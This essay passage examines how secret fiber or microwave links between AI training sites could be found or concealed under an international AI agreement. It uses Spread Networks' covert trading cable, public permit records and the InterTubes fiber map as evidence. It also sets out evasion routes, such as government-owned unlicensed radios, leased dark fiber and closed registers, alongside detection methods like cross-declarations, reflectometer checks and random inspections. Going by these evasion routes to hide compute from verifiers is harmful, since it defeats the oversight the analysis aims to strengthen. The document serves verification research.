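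### What a buried cable leaves on file

No US authority collects a filing for each fiber link inside the country, though cables that come ashore from abroad do need an FCC license. A company that lays new cable needs permission to dig from whoever controls the roads and railways in its way. In May, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) published a file on one such request, with drawings for a line belonging to the fiber company Gigapower at a single railroad crossing in Archbald, at milepost 12.91. To trace the whole line, an analyst would need the files for all the other crossings, which several offices may hold, whereas one search by licensee in the ULS returns every microwave tower.

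Permits also cover only digging. A long-distance cable contains many strands, and a company can rent two of them under a private contract and attach its own equipment at each end. The industry calls these strands dark fiber because they carry no light until the customer supplies it. Renting dark fiber in an existing cable requires no trench and therefore no permit, so even a complete set of the country's construction records would not reveal the link.

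Where permits exist, they show the middle of a route precisely. County clerks and other bodies hold documents with the exact path of a cable, according to *First Detailed Public Map of U.S. Internet Backbone Could Make It Stronger* (2015), a blog's copy of an MIT Technology Review article. But a permit for a stretch of road need not identify the two buildings the cable will connect, whereas a microwave license always gives both ends of a hop.

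The timing is better because a builder needs the permit before digging the trench, so the record predates the cable, often by months. The permit files are public, but someone has to know which office to ask. Paul Barford, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, told MIT Technology Review that some government agencies probably have their own unpublished fiber maps.

The owner's incentive is the hardest condition to replace. A microwave operator files for a license because another transmitter could disrupt its link. The main danger to a buried cable is someone else's excavator, so its owner wants only the people about to dig there to know where it is. The Archbald drawings include a reminder that Pennsylvania law requires 3 to 10 working days' notice before construction. An owner who hears of planned digging can mark the cable's location at that site without publishing a map of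 the rest.

### How Spread Networks kept its trench quiet

Spread Networks buried its fiber cable along the same corridor just before the first microwave routes appeared, so the two can be compared directly. The cable was 825 miles (1,328 km) long, and its builders wanted to keep it secret until it was ready.

*Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's book about high-frequency trading, describes the construction. By the summer of 2009, 205 crews of eight men were working on the line. They knew little beyond their own section, and their managers deliberately kept the line's purpose from them. If anyone asked, they were to answer, "Just laying fiber." They also had to report people who dug near the line or asked a lot of questions.

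Dan Spivey, the trader behind the idea, had planned the route from records. He obtained maps in Washington of the existing cables between Chicago and New York and saw that they mostly followed railroads and began to bend when they reached Pennsylvania. The only straight way through the Allegheny Mountains was the interstate highway, where the law did not allow fiber, so Spivey drew his own line across the state. *How Wall Street Got Addicted to Light-Speed Trading*, an August 2012 Wired article copied to a traders' forum, reports that Spread quietly bought up the rights of way.

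However, Spread needed permits to build. WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* reported that the company had obtained permits to blast rock and dig a new trench. Parts of the project also became public well before Spread announced it, in the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *In the Matter of the Petition of Northeastern ITS, LLC* (2009) and in local news items from GantNews and Times News (*Fiber optic cables set to be installed through West Penn*).

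| Date | Source | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New Jersey Board of Public Utilities | Spread Networks owns Northeastern ITS, which plans an east-west fiber route in New Jersey | The path, Chicago, trading |
| Before January 2010 | GantNews | Northeastern ITS will lay cable across northern and central Pennsylvania, with InfraSource as contractor | Spread Networks, both ends of the cable |
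| Early 2010 | Times News | InfraSource plans a line from Cleveland to New Jersey, along named roads in West Penn Township | The cable's owner, Chicago, trading |

Together these items nearly reveal the project. The state order connects Spread Networks with Northeastern ITS, and GantNews connects Northeastern ITS with InfraSource. GantNews also names a representative, "Gwin Dobson", which looks like a reporter's mistake for Gwin, Dobson and Foreman, the engineering firm that presented the Cleveland–New Jersey line to West Penn's supervisors. The last connection is an inference, since a contractor can have several jobs at once. But it would be odd for the same contractor and engineers to plan two separate long-distance cables across Pennsylvania that winter.

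The order came out 14 months before Spread's public debut. Anyone who read it would have learned who the investors were, that Barksdale Communications held 75%, and that the cable might connect "highly valued data-centric facilities" in New Jersey. The company had filed its finances under seal. It needed the state's approval because it intended to sell telecommunications services. A developer laying cable only between its own buildings might not have to make such a filing.

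The documents were easy to overlook because they described the cable truthfully but incompletely, and a permit office has no reason to ask who the most valuable customer will be. GantNews repeated the company's promise of a "carrier neutral telecommunications backbone" for communities in northern Pennsylvania. Cyclists who had watched crews dig beside their road in 2010 told Lewis that a local official had described the line as a government project to bring fast internet to colleges. It was not a government project, but a 2012 press release from Northeastern ITS does list schools and universities among the customers it could serve.

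Even Telecom Ramblings, a blog about the fiber business, mistakenly attributed steady rumors of a "stealth" build between New York and Chicago to two other fiber projects. It learned about Spread when a reader sent a link to the company's new website, shortly before the planned opening in July 2010. By then, a filing with the US securities regulator had also suggested that the company had raised about $75 million in debt. On June 22, the day Spread was due to present the line at a trade show, Hardy (2010) wrote in *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber route* that "It’s not easy to keep a fiber build quiet." Spread Networks (2010) announced on August 16 that the line was in service.

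The fiber project stayed secret through at least a year of digging by well over a thousand people. The microwave builders also kept their owners' names secret, but not their routes, which anyone could have mapped from the ULS while the applications were pending.

### What the trading data could reveal about the cable

The cable did show up in market response times. The times that Laughlin and colleagues give imply that markets in New Jersey reacted to those in Chicago 0.6 to 1.3 ms sooner after it opened in August 2010. The gain depended on which older route a trader had used. According to the Wired article, the fastest older route took 14.5 ms for a round trip but had too little capacity, so most customers used one that took 15.9 ms. Spread's cable took 13.3 ms, which saved those customers 1.3 ms in each direction.

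An analyst with only the exchanges' timestamps could therefore have inferred that a faster link had opened. Finding it would have been another matter. Light needs about 5 microseconds for each kilometer of fiber, so a one-way time of 6.65 ms means a cable no longer than 1,330 km. The straight-line distance from Chicago to Carteret is roughly 1,120 km. A path of length *L* between two points a distance *d* apart can stray from the straight line at its midpoint by at most

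½ × √(*L*² − *d*²) = ½ × √(1,330² − 1,120²) ≈ 360 km

Based on latency alone, the cable could have run anywhere from southern Ontario to West Virginia. Latency doesn't locate a microwave network any more precisely, but the license files gave the tower locations. AI sites would not provide even latency evidence, because they don't publish timestamped records of what they do.

Fiber and microwave links expose their owners in different ways. In *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, the epilogue of *Flash Boys*, Lewis follows Spread's cable by bicycle through a valley near Boalsburg, in central Pennsylvania. White poles with orange domes mark the cable every few hundred yards, and he notes that a cyclist could follow them all the way to the exchanges at either end. The poles had gone up about three and a half years before his January ride. That would be around the time the line opened, when the company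 no longer needed the secret and had customers to protect.

A microwave tower on a mountain above the same road was one of a chain of 38 between Chicago and New Jersey. A metal plate on its fence showed an FCC number, 1215095. Lewis writes that a person could trace this number to the firm behind the tower in a day on the internet, though he doesn't name the firm. Themis Trading used the same number to locate the tower, giving its township and its coordinates to a millionth of a degree. The number probably identifies the structure rather than a license, because microwave licenses have call signs such as WQXM543, but anyone can search the ULS for licenses at those coordinates. A pole beside the road is strong evidence that a fiber cable passes there, but it doesn't lead to a list of the companies with strands inside.

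### Mapping the carriers' fiber

In 2015, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues published *InterTubes*, the best-known attempt at a public map of US long-distance fiber. They worked mainly from maps that large internet providers and cable companies had made available. The project took several researchers four years, according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security* (2015).

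*InterTubes* describes the work in four steps:

1. Combine the providers' maps that show the geographic course of each cable.
2. Check the result against public records, such as documents about utility rights of way, and work out where providers share a conduit (the buried duct or trench that holds the cables).
3. Add links from maps that show only which places a cable connects.
4. Use public records again to infer where those links run.

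Slides on *InterTubes* by the same researchers give totals of 273 places, 542 conduits between them, and 2,411 links, where each link is one provider's use of a conduit. That is an average of about 4.4 providers per conduit. Because digging is expensive, providers often share conduits, so even a perfect map of the trenches would not show who uses them.

The map covers only long-haul fiber. Schneider (2017) explains in *InterTubes*, a seminar talk on the study, that a link counts if it is at least 30 miles (48 km) long, connects places with at least 100,000 people, or has at least two providers. A 40 km cable between two rural data centers with a single user meets none of these criteria. The map also omits cables within cities, undersea cables and connections to cell towers, according to the researchers' slides. The missing city cables matter most here, since large data centers often cluster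 near one another and may need only a local cable.

A more basic limit is that *InterTubes* began with links that a provider had already put on a map, and used permits to check and place them. HFTNetView began with license filings, so a company could appear on its map without having publicized its network. A company that kept its cable secret, as Spread did until June 2010, would be absent from the first and third steps of *InterTubes*, and the other two would have nothing to check. Starting from permits could in principle fill this gap, but somebody would have to collect them from local offices across the country and then separate new long-distance cables from routine work connecting homes and businesses.

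*Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) tested the distances in the *InterTubes* map. Many of the lengths it obtained were close to those in the *InterTubes* data, but many others differed significantly, partly because some pairs of cities had several fiber routes between them. The path was also unknown for 31 of the 540 links in the data, about 6%. These results are good enough for studying the speed or resilience of the internet as a whole. They also show how a second cable between two cities can go unnoticed when the map already has one.

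The map does not show who leases a particular strand or how much data it carries, which would be the two most useful facts about an undeclared link. A microwave license gives a maximum data rate, and the width of the channel limits how far the operator can exceed it. A fiber customer can multiply the capacity of a strand by replacing the equipment at its two ends, without digging, telling anyone, or changing anything visible along the route. Two pairs of strands are enough for ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model across two sites.

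### A hider who does not obey the filing rules

The trading firms were unusually easy to map because, although they hid behind shell companies, they filed their towers' positions accurately. Doing otherwise was too risky. An unlicensed transmitter on a crowded corridor would interfere with rivals, who had every reason to complain, and a firm that lost its licenses would lose its network. So the maps show what can be learned about companies that conceal their identity but obey the licensing law. A government that wants to evade an AI agreement is in a much stronger position because it writes the law.

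In the United States, section 305 of the Communications Act already exempts radio stations that the federal government owns and operates from FCC licensing. NTIA assigns their frequencies but does not publish the individual assignments. If a federal agency ran its own microwave link between two AI sites, a search of the ULS would not find it. The exemption does not cover a private company that transmits from its own station under a government contract, but the agency could get around that by owning and operating the radios itself.

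A government can also close part of a public register. The FCC has already withheld parts of the shortwave traders' applications for commercial reasons. Exempting links that serve national security would go only slightly further. Outsiders might notice that records had disappeared, particularly if they had kept earlier copies, but they would not know what the new records contained.

A government that wants fiber has still more freedom. It may be able to dig on its own land without applying to a township, and it can change a rule like the one that kept Spread away from the interstate highway. It can also ask a carrier for strands in a cable buried years ago.

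The value of a clean search therefore depends on who is hiding. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that two sites have a secret link, and that such a link, if it existed, would appear in the register with probability *f*. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a link becomes

*p* × (1 − *f*) / (*p* × (1 − *f*) + 1 − *p*)

These figures are only illustrative. If *p* is 20%, the owner obeys the filing rules and *f* is 95%, finding nothing cuts the probability to about 1%. If the owner is a government that files only when it chooses to, and *f* is 10%, the same search of the same database cuts the probability only from 20% to 18%.

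The method still works when a government makes a mistake or depends on others. A private contractor may apply for a township permit, as InfraSource did in Pennsylvania, or a regulator in a neighboring country may publish the far end of a link. A positive result in the records would be worth following up whoever the hider was, but a negative result loses its value when the hider is a government.

### Could an agreement create its own register?

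A supporter of the method can reply that microwave links are public only because lawmakers created a duty to file, and that an agreement on AI could create one for fiber. It could require each party to declare every connection that leaves an AI site, including leased strands, which no permit office records. Each declaration would list the cable's path, the building at the other end, the owner, the customer, the number of strands and the maximum data rate.

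The reply is largely right. A duty to declare would also spare inspectors the hardest part of the problem, proving what encrypted traffic contains. If the parties agree that any unlisted connection is a violation, an inspector who finds one doesn't have to show that a developer used it for training. The duty would not stop a developer from sending training updates over a listed connection, such as an ordinary internet line, so the agreement would need separate rules for listed connections.

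But requiring filings does not make them accurate. Microwave filings are fairly reliable because other operators have a stake in them. Neighboring operators check a new link against their own before the application is submitted, and a licensee who gives false coordinates risks losing interference protection at the real ones. Nobody else is harmed if a data center leaves a fiber strand off its list. An agreement would therefore have to add its own checks, and the most useful ones compare a declaration with evidence that the declaring party did not produce.

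One way is to collect the same fact from several parties. In the ULS, a hop licensed at only one end is suspect if the rest of the route runs both ways. For fiber, a rule could require the sites at both ends and the carrier that owns the cable to declare the connection separately. A strand that only the carrier listed would be an obvious lead. To hide a link, all three would have to leave it out, which would be hard for a private developer who rents from an independent carrier but easier for a government that controls the carrier and both sites.

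Inspectors could also compare construction records (permits, railroad crossings and requests to excavators) with the declared cables near each AI site, which is a much smaller task than mapping a whole country. A new trench that leads to a site's fence but matches no declared cable would need an explanation. This check would catch new digging but miss any strand in a cable laid before the agreement.

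The strongest check is at the building, because every cable has to enter it somewhere. An inspector with access could count the strands that come through the wall and compare them with the declaration. A standard instrument, the optical time-domain reflectometer, can then measure how far a strand runs. It sends a pulse of light into the glass and times the reflection from the far end. Since light needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer in each direction, the length is

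length in km ≈ echo time in microseconds / 10

Suppose a site's operator declares that a strand ends at a carrier's exchange 15 km away. The echo should return after about 150 microseconds, or slightly more if there is spare cable coiled along the route. An echo after 400 microseconds would mean that the strand is 40 km long and goes somewhere else. The test can't measure the full length of long cables, because they need equipment along the way to boost the signal and the reading would normally stop at the first such equipment. On Spread's line, this equipment stood in huts every 120 km. The operator could also end the strand at the declared exchange and connect it to another strand. Inspectors would then need the carrier's records or access to the exchange.

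They would not have to visit every site. Imagine 1,000 declared sites, of which 20 belong to a secret network, and inspectors who choose 100 at random. Each of the 20 has a 10% chance of a visit, so the chance that at least one gets a visit is about

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If an inspection finds the hidden strand only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 64%. An evader with only two sites would be much safer, with a 19% chance that inspectors visit either one. Random visits therefore work best against an evader who splits a large run across many small sites. One with two large sites could expect to escape detection unless inspectors visited large sites every time.
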